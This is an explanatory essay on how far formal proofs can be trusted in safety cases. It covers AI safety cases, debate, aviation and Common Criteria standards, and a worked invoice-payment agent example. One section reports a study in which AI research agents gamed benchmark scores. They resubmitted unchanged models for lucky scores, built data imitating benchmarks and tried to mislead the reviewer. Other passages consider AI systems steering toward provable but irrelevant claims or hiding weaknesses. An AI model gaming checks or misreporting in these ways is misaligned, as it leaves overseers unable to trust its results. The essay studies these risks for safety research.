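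*Automating Quality Assessment with NLP of LLM-Generated Defeaters* (2026) describes a classifier, trained on expert judgements, that scores defeaters written by a language model. According to the paper, earlier studies generated pieces of safety cases without systematically evaluating their quality. An automatic score would be useful, but if developers rewarded systems for high scores, the classifier would become another checker for those systems to satisfy.

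### Automated alignment researchers

The best evidence about what happens when AI systems optimise a safety score comes from experiments on models. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes teams of AI agents built at Anthropic with Claude Opus 4.8. Each team worked on one of ten known failures, such as deception or sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief). An agent read the literature, wrote down a training method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and received a score on three to five benchmarks. It then tried again, for up to 48 hours.

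Chen and colleagues hid one more benchmark from the agents to test whether the improvements were real. For all ten failures, the top-scoring method beat the untrained model on this hidden test. The selected methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 experienced safety researchers, who each had up to eight hours to propose an idea. On the seven failures the researchers addressed, the agents' best method beat the best human idea after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150. Picking the highest of many noisy scores exaggerates how good that method is. If all 150 methods were equally good and each score had a typical random error of two points, the best would look about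 five points better than it was.

The hidden test counts against a simple version of the worry, since agents that optimised what they could measure still produced improvements that carried over to it. The design probably helped. Every team had to improve on several benchmarks, and the score was a geometric mean, so an agent couldn't make up for a neglected benchmark with progress on the easy ones. For example, results of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of zero. Each agent also had to describe its method before training, in a document that nobody could later edit. When Chen and colleagues had agents optimise a single benchmark, the improvement didn't generalise. A proof checker used alone may be more like that single benchmark.

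Despite their numbers, the agents also explored a narrow range of methods. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained a model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and for power-seeking, 95% belonged to the same family. This didn't seem to hurt their scores, but in a safety assessment, similar methods may all fail for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that each suggest a model isn't scheming but all depend on one theory of how models behave.

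A monitor flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods, or 2.4%, as cheating. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a lucky score. In ten it built training data that imitated a benchmark, and in eight it tried to mislead the reviewer; some cases fell into more than one group. One agent planned to "defend it as a generic pressure pattern if I diversify the phrasings enough". The only flagged method to reach the top three on its leaderboard was a lucky resubmission. The 2.4% includes only what the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

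These results all concern failures that someone already knew how to measure. Chen and colleagues warn that the results may not extend to research that is hard to supervise, and that agents have nothing to optimise when a failure has no benchmark. Choosing the claims for a safety case is much closer to hard-to-supervise research.

### The case for theory

In 2026 Geoffrey Irving, who helped design the debate safety case, founded Resolution with researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus. The nonprofit intends to automate much of alignment theory. Coefficient Giving has since granted it up to $160 million, of which $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution's founders claim that theory has "more sources of ground truth than empirical metric climbing".

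Proofs give an unusually reliable training signal. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit, Irving said theory could be easier to automate than experiments because a proof is a "purely verifiable reward" and models are better at tasks with such rewards. Anthropic's agents resubmitted their models in the hope of passing by chance, but this would not work with a false proof because a sound checker would reject it every time.

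Theory also lets researchers make predictions and test them, so a bad idea has to pass both the mathematics and the experiment. As with argument legs, this helps most if the two checks fail for different reasons.

Optimising experimental scores can also cause drift. Irving gives the example of a program that trains at Go against a single weak opponent, learns to exploit that opponent's mistakes, and then loses badly to a strong one. He expects today's safety experiments to mislead researchers in a similar way, because the models in them are not yet superhuman. A mathematical model can at least describe a system nobody has built, such as two debaters far more capable than their judge.

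A proof that something fails can be as useful as a proof that it works. If a theorem shows that a widely used training method can't be safe under plausible assumptions, the theorem is fairly clearly relevant to that method. Resolution plans to publish such negative results as readily as successes.

Irving would have people supply the relevance by choosing the definitions and deciding how to model the problem, while machines propose conjectures, prove them or find counterexamples. This division is sensible as long as people can keep up. If five mathematicians can each judge two results a day and the machines prove 1,000 a day, the mathematicians would see 1% of the results, and that 1% would have to be selected some other way. Bowkis and colleagues point out that asking an agent to pick out the key papers only moves the problem, because the assessment then depends on the agent's judgement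 of what is important.

Resolution's founders acknowledge that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics, and that models don't yet have the judgement of the best human researchers. They call their own future theorems "toy" and say that experiments could always strengthen confidence in them. They are also not sure that automation will work in time, and here they cite the paper by Bowkis and colleagues, which Irving co-wrote. So the two sides mostly agree about the mechanism. Bowkis and colleagues modelled the kind of programme they criticise partly on a 2025 proposal by the writer Joe Carlsmith, and they object that nobody can yet train agents to do its fuzzy parts reliably.

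Resolution is betting on the top row of the earlier table, where a proved claim is more likely than average to matter. This looks reasonable when skilled people write the definitions and experiments test the results. It looks much less reasonable when an AI system writes the definitions as well as the proofs, because it can then choose definitions that make its theorems easy to prove.

### What would settle it

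None of these studies tests for drift directly. A direct test would have an AI system write safety arguments over many rounds and measure whether its claims become more provable and less relevant. The invoice firm could set one up as follows:

1. Build a test copy of the payment system and plant several known weaknesses, such as a login to the bank's website that bypasses the program.
2. Have one group of AI systems write safety cases with a reward for each proved claim, and another group write them with no such reward.
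3. Have experts rate how much each claim would reduce their doubt about the top claim, without telling them which group wrote it or whether it has a proof.
4. Count how many planted weaknesses each safety case mentions.

The planted weaknesses matter because experts might share the systems' blind spots. If the rewarded group proved more claims in each round while its ratings and its count of weaknesses fell, the critics would be right about that setting. If both measures held steady or rose, the result would favour Resolution.

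Detecting a small effect would take many rated claims. For an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the relevant share from 20% to 14%, the firm would need about 600 rated claims in each group. It would need only about 50 to detect a fall from 20% to 3%, as in the bottom row after five rounds, so the test should run for many rounds.

Variations on the test could also separate the causes. If the drift disappeared when the firm stopped rewarding proofs, the checker would probably be responsible. If it continued until the firm changed how reviewers scored the reports, the reviewers' preferences would be the more likely cause. Deception would be harder to establish, but one sign would be that the system described a weakness accurately in its private notes and left it out of the safety case.

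Resolution's research could be tested on its predictions. For example, its theorists might prove in a simplified model that one way of training debaters fails and another succeeds. If larger models later failed in the predicted way, and no experiment had shown that failure before the prediction, automated theory would have found something relevant. If the theorems kept accumulating but experiments showed none of the failures they described, the critics who expected plausible but irrelevant theory would look right.

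## Do formal parts make readers trust an argument too much?

A correct proof of the right property can still mislead readers of a safety case if they give it too much weight. The risk is greater if an AI system writes the case, because a system trained on reviewers' approval will learn to supply whatever impresses them.

### Rigour in the easy places

Strigini (2004), in *Formalism and judgement in assurance cases*, observed that writers usually set out the raw evidence more rigorously than the rest of a safety case. By raw evidence he meant test results, verification results and whatever follows from them by simple calculation. He called setting it out "the easy part", since it takes only commitment and enough effort. The hard part is getting from the evidence to a decision, for which writers often rely on expert judgement. An expert declares the evidence sufficient, and nobody can examine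 the reasoning because the expert hasn't written it down and may not be fully aware of it.

Strigini thinks a rigorous argument should spell out the steps where mistakes are likely and leave the obvious ones to judgement. By that standard, the invoice firm has been rigorous about the wrong claim. Reviewers can follow every line of the proof about the $10,000 cap, but for the claim that at most ten payments a month are wrong, they have some trial runs and someone's opinion.

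Strigini also warned that "even results that are known to be untrustworthy will affect decision-making". This remark was about Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how the probabilities of claims depend on one another, not about proofs. He had found small networks useful for finding mistakes in an argument, but people tended to build networks too large for them to understand, and the resulting numbers influenced them anyway. He suspected that managers could also become more confident in weakly supported opinions than the experts who supplied those opinions.

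Strigini also observed that an organisation that has spent heavily on evidence wants that evidence to count for something. This applies directly to proofs, since managers who have paid for a year of verification won't want to hear that it raises the lower bound on their confidence only from 0.65 to 0.699. Strigini was writing from experience and reported no experiment. He asked for research on how often safety cases turn out to be accurate.

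### An equation with no meaning

The nearest experiment comes from Kimmo Eriksson's *The nonsense math effect* (2012). Eriksson had moved from pure mathematics into social science and suspected that people there were too much in awe of mathematics. He paid 200 American adults with postgraduate degrees 50 cents each to read two published abstracts and rate the quality of the research from 0 to 100. One abstract was about food sharing among islanders in the Torres Strait, and the other was about how a criminal record affects job seekers.

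Half of the participants saw an extra sentence at the end of the first abstract, and the other half saw it at the end of the second. The sentence mentioned a mathematical model of "sequential effects" and included an equation. Eriksson had adapted it from a paper on reaction times, and it had nothing to do with either abstract. On average, participants rated the abstract with the equation 4.7 points higher than the one without. The last column of the table gives the 95% confidence intervals calculated from his averages and standard deviations.

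| Field of degree | Participants | Average advantage of the equation, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, science, technology | 69 | −1.3 | −5.9 to 3.3 |
| Medicine | 16 | 3.0 | −5.5 to 11.5 |
| Humanities, social science | 84 | 6.6 | 2.0 to 11.2 |
| Other, such as education | 31 | 13.9 | 5.4 to 22.4 |

The equation swayed people who had read over 100 research reports no less than it swayed those who had read 10 to 100.

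The experiment was a quick online task with nothing at stake, and the average effect was small compared with how much the ratings varied. Eriksson didn't test why the technical group was unaffected, and he notes that something other than mathematical training may explain it. Even so, the result gives some reason to worry that formal proofs will make executives, lawyers and officials trust safety cases too much. It is less reassuring about engineers than it looks, because the equation in the experiment was meaningless, while proofs in safety cases are usually correct. A technical reader can easily spot a meaningless equation, but has to understand the whole argument to see that a correct theorem is irrelevant to it.

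Nobody seems to have published a direct replication, and the closest related studies have conflicting results. Weisberg and colleagues reported in 2008 that irrelevant neuroscience made explanations of psychological findings more satisfying to non-experts, but not to neuroscientists. *Deconstructing the seductive allure of neuroscience explanations* found the effect on non-experts again. In one of its experiments, 255 people generally picked the better of two explanations, except when only the worse one contained neuroscience.

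Charts, however, don't seem to make readers more trusting. Tal and Wansink (2014), in *Blinded with science*, reported that trivial graphs and formulas made people believe more strongly that a product worked. Dragicevic and Jansen (2018), in *Blinded with Science or Informed by Charts?*, failed in four attempts to reproduce the result for charts. Adding a chart made the text no more persuasive, and sometimes less, though it may have slightly improved readers' understanding of a drug's benefit. Since readers evidently aren't impressed by everything that looks scientific, the effect of proofs needs to be tested separately.

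### A microprocessor with a claim of proof

Customers can also read too much into the word "proved". In the 1980s the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British Ministry of Defence laboratory, designed a microprocessor called VIPER for safety-critical uses such as aircraft and reactor control. Cullyer's *Hardware integrity* presented it as the first product of research into chips that "can be proved to be functionally correct". *The VIPER Microprocessor* (Kershaw, 1987) introduced it as a design for ultra-reliable systems.

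The designers described the chip at several levels, from a model of how it executes instructions down to its logic gates. Proving the whole design correct required connecting each level to the next. Machine-assisted proofs covered some of these connections, but nobody proved them all. MacKenzie's *The fangs of the VIPER*, a 1991 article in *Nature*, cites a technical report whose title includes the words "Partial Verification".

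In Parliament that June, the MP Tam Dalyell asked about the ministry's announcements on VIPER's reliability, its role in the chip's market launch and its dealings with a company called Charter Technologies (Hansard, 1991). The minister had nothing to add to an earlier answer.

A partly verified chip may work perfectly well, so the gap in the proofs doesn't show that VIPER was unsafe. But even if every completed proof was correct, it was false to call the chip "proved correct". Cullyer's phrase described what the research aimed to make possible, and a buyer could easily think it described what had already been done.

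### Which mistakes can a checker catch?

Too much trust in formal parts would do less harm if formalising removed most of the mistakes from safety arguments. The best data on this come from *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments*, in which Greenwell, Knight and colleagues examined three industrial safety cases. Graydon later asked which of the mistakes they found were of a kind a computer can detect.

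A formal fallacy is a flaw in an argument's form, visible even if meaningless symbols replace all the words. A proof checker would reject this argument, for example: "If the program works, no payment exceeds $10,000. No payment has exceeded $10,000. Therefore the program works." An informal fallacy depends on what the words mean or on facts about the world. Greenwell and colleagues found 45 fallacies of seven kinds, and Graydon argues that none of the seven is strictly formal. The table shows how each kind might look in the invoice firm's safety case.

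| Kind of fallacy | Number found | Example | Why checking may not catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 16 | Nobody has complained, so at most ten payments a month are wrong | The writer can enter the inference as a rule |
| Fallacious use of language | 10 | "Payment" includes refunds in one claim but not in another | The symbol is precise, but its English definition may be ambiguous |
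| Omission of key evidence | 5 | The case leaves out last year's forged invoices | The logic doesn't determine which evidence matters |
| Red herring | 5 | The agent won an industry award, so it is safe | The writer can enter a rule that makes the award relevant |
| Hasty generalisation | 4 | Ten suppliers sent genuine invoices, so all suppliers do | The checker can't compare a list with the world |
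| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | The cap is $10,000, so monthly losses are at most $10,000 | The writer can enter this step as a rule too |
| Fallacy of composition | 2 | The agent and the bank's software are each safe, so they are safe together | The checker can't discover how the two interact |

Graydon found eleven papers that proposed putting the content of arguments into symbolic, deductive logic. Only one tried to show that machine checking would solve a real problem, and it cited Greenwell's fallacies, which are not the kind that machine checking catches.

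The table is weaker evidence against formalisation than it looks. A writer who has to enter "no complaints implies at most ten wrong payments" as a rule puts the mistake on its own line, where a reviewer can object to it. The 45 fallacies also include only those that people noticed, so if people are poor at noticing formal fallacies, the three safety cases may have contained some that nobody reported. Graydon accepts that nobody knows how good reviewers are at noticing them.

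### The Desert Bank

Graydon illustrates the limits of checking with a short argument in Prolog, a programming language for logical inference:

1. The Desert Bank is a bank.
2. Banks are next to rivers.
3. If a thing is of a certain kind, and that kind is next to something, the thing is next to it too.

From the premises that the Desert Bank is a bank and that banks are next to rivers, Prolog derives that the Desert Bank is next to a river. The inference is valid, but "bank" means a financial institution in the first premise and the edge of a river in the second. Nobody would miss this in a three-line argument, but in a long safety case the two uses of a word could be hundreds of pages apart.

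The example is a problem for any plan in which people check the premises and a machine checks the reasoning. Both statements about banks are true in their ordinary sense, so a reviewer who checked them one at a time, without seeing how the argument combines them, would find nothing wrong.

Graydon also describes the reverse case, in which a premise looks like a mistake but may not be one. For example, a safety argument may include a task's running time, measured on the false assumption that no other task interrupts it. The figure can be acceptable if a later step allows for interruptions. To find out whether one does, a reviewer has to follow the premise through the argument, including the part that the machine has already checked.

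### Rushby's reply

Rushby notes that the safety case for a real system typically runs to thousands of pages, and he takes the disagreements among Greenwell's reviewers as a sign that people can't check such arguments reliably. A machine can check whether the conclusion follows from the premises, which frees experts to ask whether the premises are true and complete.

He would have those experts switch premises off and see whether the conclusion still holds, rather than read passively, because people tend to look for confirmation of what they already believe. He would also have engineers break large documents into narrow claims, which people can judge more easily. For a car's brakes, a claim about the maximum stopping distance is easier to assess than the equations a simulator uses to calculate the exact deceleration.

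Rushby also adopts Patrick Steele and John Knight's idea of treating a safety case as a designed product that can itself fail. Such a failure is a "certification accident", a decision to approve a system that may be unsafe. Engineers should therefore look for hazards in the safety case as they do in the system. On this view, a reader's misplaced trust in a proof is one of the hazards they should design against.

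This partly answers the Desert Bank example. A reviewer who switched off the premise about rivers would see that the conclusion depends on it, and might then ask which banks it refers to. But the reviewer needs a reason to choose that premise, and a large argument may have thousands.

There is little evidence for Rushby's position. Formalising Holloway's example exposed a paragraph that didn't connect to the rest, and theorem provers had found subtle flaws in Rushby's own verification proofs. The disagreement between Greenwell's reviewers supports Rushby less than it appears to. One bad step can fit the definitions of several fallacies, as Graydon points out, so some disagreement is normal. The fallacies were also informal, so a theorem prover wouldn't have settled the disagreement.

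A 2008 method for security requirements by Charles Haley and colleagues offers some further support. Engineers first write a formal argument that a system could meet its security requirements, then justify the argument's assumptions informally. Haley and colleagues reported that the formal step reveals which facts about the system's surroundings are critical. Some of their industrial partners saw no use for this step and wanted to go straight to the informal one. Haley and colleagues replied that the formal step supplies the assumptions to test, but as Graydon notes, they didn't explain why it had to be formal.

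Most of this evidence concerns people who write arguments. Formalising an argument makes the writer think about every step, which is probably how Rushby noticed the loose paragraph. But a reader of the finished version may learn only that a checker accepted it. Formalising could therefore help the engineers who do it and still make their readers overconfident.

### Experiments that could settle it

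Graydon proposed five experiments with volunteers:

1. One group reviews an argument for informal fallacies only, and another looks for both kinds. The researchers compare the time taken and count the formal fallacies that people miss.
2. Volunteers turn an informal argument into a formal one while the researchers time them.
3. People from the backgrounds that safety cases have to serve, such as managers and mechanical engineers, read a formal or an informal version. The researchers compare speed and comprehension.
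4. Volunteers fill in a standard argument template, either by hand or with a tool that checks the entries, and the researchers compare the error rates.
5. Assessors judge whether the evidence is sufficient, using one version or the other. The researchers compare how long they take and how far they agree.

The five proposed studies would measure whether formalising saves work and whether it reduces readers' understanding. Graydon warns that formalising could make systems less safe if readers' misunderstandings cause more errors than the checker finds. But none of the studies would directly measure whether a proof makes readers too confident.

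Eriksson's design could test whether a formal proof makes readers trust a safety case too much. Each reviewer would read two safety cases of similar quality and rate their confidence in each top claim. One case, chosen at random, would include a correct machine-checked proof of something almost irrelevant to its top claim, such as "no payment has a negative amount". If reviewers gave higher average ratings to the cases with the proof, that would be evidence of misplaced trust. If ratings varied as much as Eriksson's did, the study would need about 160 reviewers for an 80% chance of detecting an effect the size of his, or about 35 for an effect of ten points. Researchers could also plant a flaw in the informal part of each case and check whether reviewers missed it more often when the proof was there.

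It is unclear whether anyone has run experiments like these on AI safety cases. Graydon's survey came out years before researchers proposed safety cases for frontier models. Yu and colleagues had language models review safety cases, but they were testing the quality of the reviews.

The experiment would be cheap to run on AI reviewers, and there is some reason to expect an effect, since the AI judge in Kenton and colleagues' experiments favoured long answers. But the results might not apply to people. In Carro and colleagues' experiments, reading a debate made people more accurate, while one of the AI judges appeared to become less accurate.

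## How can a reviewer tell whether a proof matters to the conclusion?

A reviewer can find out how much a proof matters without following its steps. Five tests help:

1. Delete the proven sub-claim and see whether the argument still goes through.
2. Grant the sub-claim for free and see how much doubt remains.
3. Look for a harmful outcome in which the theorem is still true.
4. List every assumption with its evidence, its owner and the sign that it has failed.
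5. Ask whether one cause could break both the proof and the evidence offered beside it.

The tests assume that the formal statement means what its English version says, which a reviewer has to confirm using the separate checks on single statements. The invoice firm's original safety case is small enough to try all five tests on. The firm's program caps each payment at $10,000, and the safety case's top claim is that wrong payments cost at most $100,000 a month.

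### Is the proven claim needed?

A reviewer can delete the claim that was proved and check whether the conclusion still follows. Suppose a safety case concludes that wrong payments will total at most $100,000, because there will be at most ten and a cap limits each to $10,000. Without the cap, the argument fails, because ten wrong payments could total any amount. Suppose the safety case also contains a proof that no payment has a negative amount. Without that claim, ten payments of at most $10,000 each still total at most $100,000, so the proof doesn't support this conclusion, however hard it was to produce. If the engineers have written the argument in logic, as Rushby did, a theorem prover can run this test on every premise.

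A claim can be useful as a backup even if the argument holds without it. If an insurer agreed to refund losses above $100,000 a month, the argument would hold without the cap, but the cap would still protect the firm if the insurer refused to pay. When an argument has several lines of support, the reviewer should delete claims together as well as one at a time.

Deleting the cap premise shows that the argument needs it, but not that the cap needs a proof. On the sum-of-doubts bound, the firm's doubts about its four premises add up to 0.40, and being certain of the cap would lower the sum only to 0.35. The firm can calculate this before paying for a proof. If its directors want the doubt below 0.30 before they let the agent pay bills, they need other evidence as well.

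### What could still go wrong?

Every theorem about a program leaves some harmful outcome possible, so finding one doesn't discredit the proof. The search is more informative if the reviewer first lists ways the top claim could fail, without looking at the theorem, and then marks the ones that the theorem rules out. The list for the invoice firm might be:

- The agent misreads a $4,000 invoice as $400,000.
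- A forger sends one invoice for $250,000.
- A forger sends thirty invoices for $9,900 each.
- After a crash, the agent pays forty bills of $3,000 a second time.
- The agent pays a fraudster $150,000 with a company card saved on a supplier's website.

The theorem about the cap rules out two of the five outcomes, the misread invoice and the single large forgery. The other three would cost $297,000, $120,000 and $150,000 even if the cap worked perfectly. The theorem about negative amounts rules out none of the five. The list shows the reviewer which outcomes the rest of the safety case has to address, but the number ruled out isn't a score, since the outcomes aren't equally likely.

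### The assumption list

The firm's completed list might look like this:

| Assumption | Evidence | Owner | Sign that it has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| The compiled program does what its source code says | Tests of the compiled program | Software lead | The bank reports a payment above $10,000 from the program |
| Every payment passes through the program | Staff try other routes to the bank | Head of IT security | A payment on the bank statement is missing from the program's log |
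| "Amount" means the same to the program as to the bank | A test payment in each currency | Payments engineer | An amount in the log differs from the bank statement |
| At most ten payments a month are wrong | Trial runs on old invoices | Head of accounts | Clerks catch more forged invoices than usual |
| A wrong payment costs only the amount paid | None yet | Finance director | The bank or a supplier charges a fee after a wrong payment |

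The firm has relied on the assumption in the last row since it first multiplied ten payments by $10,000, but nobody had listed it as a premise to check. It is probably false. If the bank charges $25 to trace each wrong payment, ten of them could cost $100,250, which is over the limit. Lowering the cap on each payment to $9,900 would leave $1,000 a month for these fees.

Naming an owner is normal practice in older industries. Feakins and colleagues describe the "risk owner", who decides whether to accept a remaining risk or spend more on reducing it, and the hazard log, where an organisation tracks the hazards it has to deal with. If an assumption has no owner, it can fail without anyone having the job of noticing. The sign that an assumption is failing also has to appear early enough for the owner to act. A computer can compare the payment log with the bank statement every day, as run-time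 monitoring. Suppliers' complaints come too late, so the head of accounts watches for forged invoices that clerks catch.

### One cause, two failures

The firm supports the cap with both tests and a proof, but the two can share a mistake if the engineers took the test cases and the specification from the same sentence, "no payment above 10,000". That sentence doesn't mention currency, so neither the tests nor the proof would catch the £9,000 invoice. A test payment in each currency would catch the mistake because it checks the program against what the bank does instead of against that sentence.

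An intruder could also be the common cause. Someone who controls the computer that runs the program can replace the program, so that the proof no longer applies to the software the firm uses, and then edit the log to match the bank statement. Keeping the log on another computer with a different administrator would make it harder to do both.

### How aviation gives credit for proofs

Aviation regulators have to decide how much a proof should count towards approving aircraft software. The industry's standard, DO-178, sets objectives that developers must meet. Its 1992 edition mentioned formal methods only as an alternative, and according to *Proposed Formal Methods Supplement for RTCA DO 178C* (2011), applicants themselves had to convince the authorities that a proof should count. The next edition, published in December 2011, has a supplement, DO-333, that lets proofs replace some tests.

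Brown, Delseny and colleagues, in *Guidance for Using Formal Methods in a Certification Context*, described the draft supplement in 2010. Developers had to write everything they analysed in a notation with a precise mathematical meaning. They had to justify that their method was sound, meaning that it never reports a property as true when it might be false. They also had to describe and justify every assumption, for example about the range of the data or the computer that runs the program. Beyond the proof itself, the draft asked them to:

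- review whether the formal statement captures the English requirement;
- check that the property survives translation from source code into machine instructions;
- show that the requirements are complete;
- look for unintended links between inputs and outputs, and for code that serves no purpose;
- continue testing the finished program.

The completeness check replaces a warning that testers get with little extra work. They measure which parts of the code their tests have run, and if a part never runs, they may have forgotten a requirement. A proof covers every path for the requirements it deals with, so it doesn't reveal missing requirements in this way. The draft therefore called for a required output for every input condition. The invoice firm, for instance, would have to specify what the program does with an invoice that has no amount.

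Moy and Ledinot write in *Testing or Formal Verification* (2013) that under DO-333, the published supplement on formal methods, all assumptions should be "known, understood, and justified". They also acknowledge that formal methods can't detect every missing requirement. The US aviation regulator's guidance, *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (FAA, 2017, listed as active), recognises DO-333 but doesn't let developers use it alone, and they must still meet every objective for their software's level.

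Adoption was slow at first. Moy (2017), who worked for a company that makes verification tools, reported that no certification project had acknowledged using the supplement in its first five years. He attributed this to a lack of agreement about how to apply it. NASA had commissioned worked examples in 2012 to help with this. In *DO-333 Case Studies*, Cofer and Miller applied three kinds of formal analysis to a flight guidance system, though they didn't present the result as a complete certification effort.

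### The highest Common Criteria level

Common Criteria (2022) is an international standard for evaluating the security of computer products. Its highest level, EAL7, is called "formally verified design and tested". The formal work covers the design and a model of selected security policies. For the code, developers supply a structured presentation, and outside evaluators rely on analysis and testing. The evaluators must run their own tests, confirm all of the developer's test results and show that the product resists highly capable attackers. Developers must also control how they build and deliver the product. In practice, the level suits only products with a narrow security function.

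Common Criteria treats assumptions very differently from DO-333. During an evaluation, assumptions about a product's surroundings, such as that users never write down their passwords, count as true and "are not tested in any way". The evaluation can help expose unrealistic assumptions, but buyers have to check the rest themselves. This is reasonable because a manufacturer can't inspect every building where customers will install its product. But a payment program could be certified at the highest level without anyone testing whether every payment passes through it, so the buyer needs the assumption list as well as the certificate.

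### Safety cases that begin at deployment

Both standards cover how developers build a product as well as how the finished product behaves. Feakins and colleagues argue that developers of frontier AI neglect the development process in their safety cases. In older industries, engineers start a safety case early in development and update it until they retire the system. In most AI safety cases, developers argue only that a finished model is safe to deploy because they found no dangerous behaviour. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development, not merely because test flights don't crash. A similar decision for an AI model might be to change its training so that it is less useful for making weapons.

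They add that advocates justify safety cases for AI by pointing to the use of safety cases in safety-critical industries. If the AI versions leave out those industries' methods, that justification no longer applies.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could argue that a model lacks dangerous hacking abilities. Feakins and colleagues object that one of its claims, that the model poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack, rests directly on evidence, with no argument explaining why the evidence is enough. That evidence is mostly about monitoring for such attacks and responding to them.

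Goemans and colleagues accepted part of the wider criticism before it was made in 2026. They wrote that a safety case covering every risk over a system's whole life "does not seem feasible today" and offered their template as a building block for one. They focused on deployment but noted that earlier decisions, such as whether to train a model, also matter. Buhl and colleagues acknowledged in 2024 that there was no established method for frontier AI safety cases and advised against relying on them until the methods were more robust.

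The defence explains why the first templates were narrow, but it doesn't justify keeping later ones narrow. OpenAI's September 2026 guidelines apply to training runs, so practice has begun to change. Feakins and colleagues seem to overstate the point about justification, because even an explicit argument that covers only deployment is easier to criticise than a pile of test results.

Their main criticism also applies to reviews of proofs, because a reviewer who arrives after development is too late to ask for a program that is easy to prove. The results of the five tests also go out of date whenever the firm retrains its agent. The owners named on the assumption list then have to collect new evidence, and the reviewer has to reassess how much doubt remains.

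### Testing or proving

Brown and colleagues point out that proof suits requirements containing "always" or "never" better than testing. It is also worthwhile when engineers have to repeat the same check. Airbus has replaced some tests of individual functions with proofs on three aircraft, including the A380. Moy and Ledinot report that this reduced the overall effort, particularly in maintenance.

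Dassault Aviation used automated proof to check that abnormal inputs couldn't break its flight control software. Setting up the analysis took about a person-month, roughly as long as the manual review it replaced, so it saved no time on a single release. With repeated releases, it saved about a person-month each time. These figures come from people who developed or used the methods, and the comparison is with manual review, not testing.

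Airbus still tests how the functions work together, because its engineers write the requirements for this in ordinary language and the results depend on timing and hardware. Moy and Ledinot add that errors in systems already in use tend to lie in the requirements, not the code. Testing is therefore usually a better use of effort than proof when a reviewer doubts that a requirement is right or is unsure how the system's surroundings behave.

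The invoice firm's largest doubt, about the number of wrong payments, is of this kind. Suppose the firm handles 1,000 invoices a month. A trial of 300 representative invoices with no wrong payment would support an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, or an average of ten wrong payments a month. That bound is too high, because at a 1% rate more than ten payments would be wrong in about four months out of ten. If the trial covered 630 invoices with no wrong payment, the bound would be about 0.48%, and at that rate more than ten payments would be wrong in about one month out of a hundred. The trial would still miss new kinds of forgery, so the firm should also pay someone to try to fool the agent.

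If a clerk needs ten minutes to check each result, 630 trials take 105 hours. Suppose the trials raise the firm's confidence in this premise from 0.80 to 0.95, and proving the two-line program takes four hours and removes 0.049 of doubt. The proof then removes more than eight times as much doubt per hour, so the firm should do it first and then run the trials. If the program were complicated enough that the proof took 160 hours, the trials would remove more than four times as much doubt per hour, and the firm should start with them.
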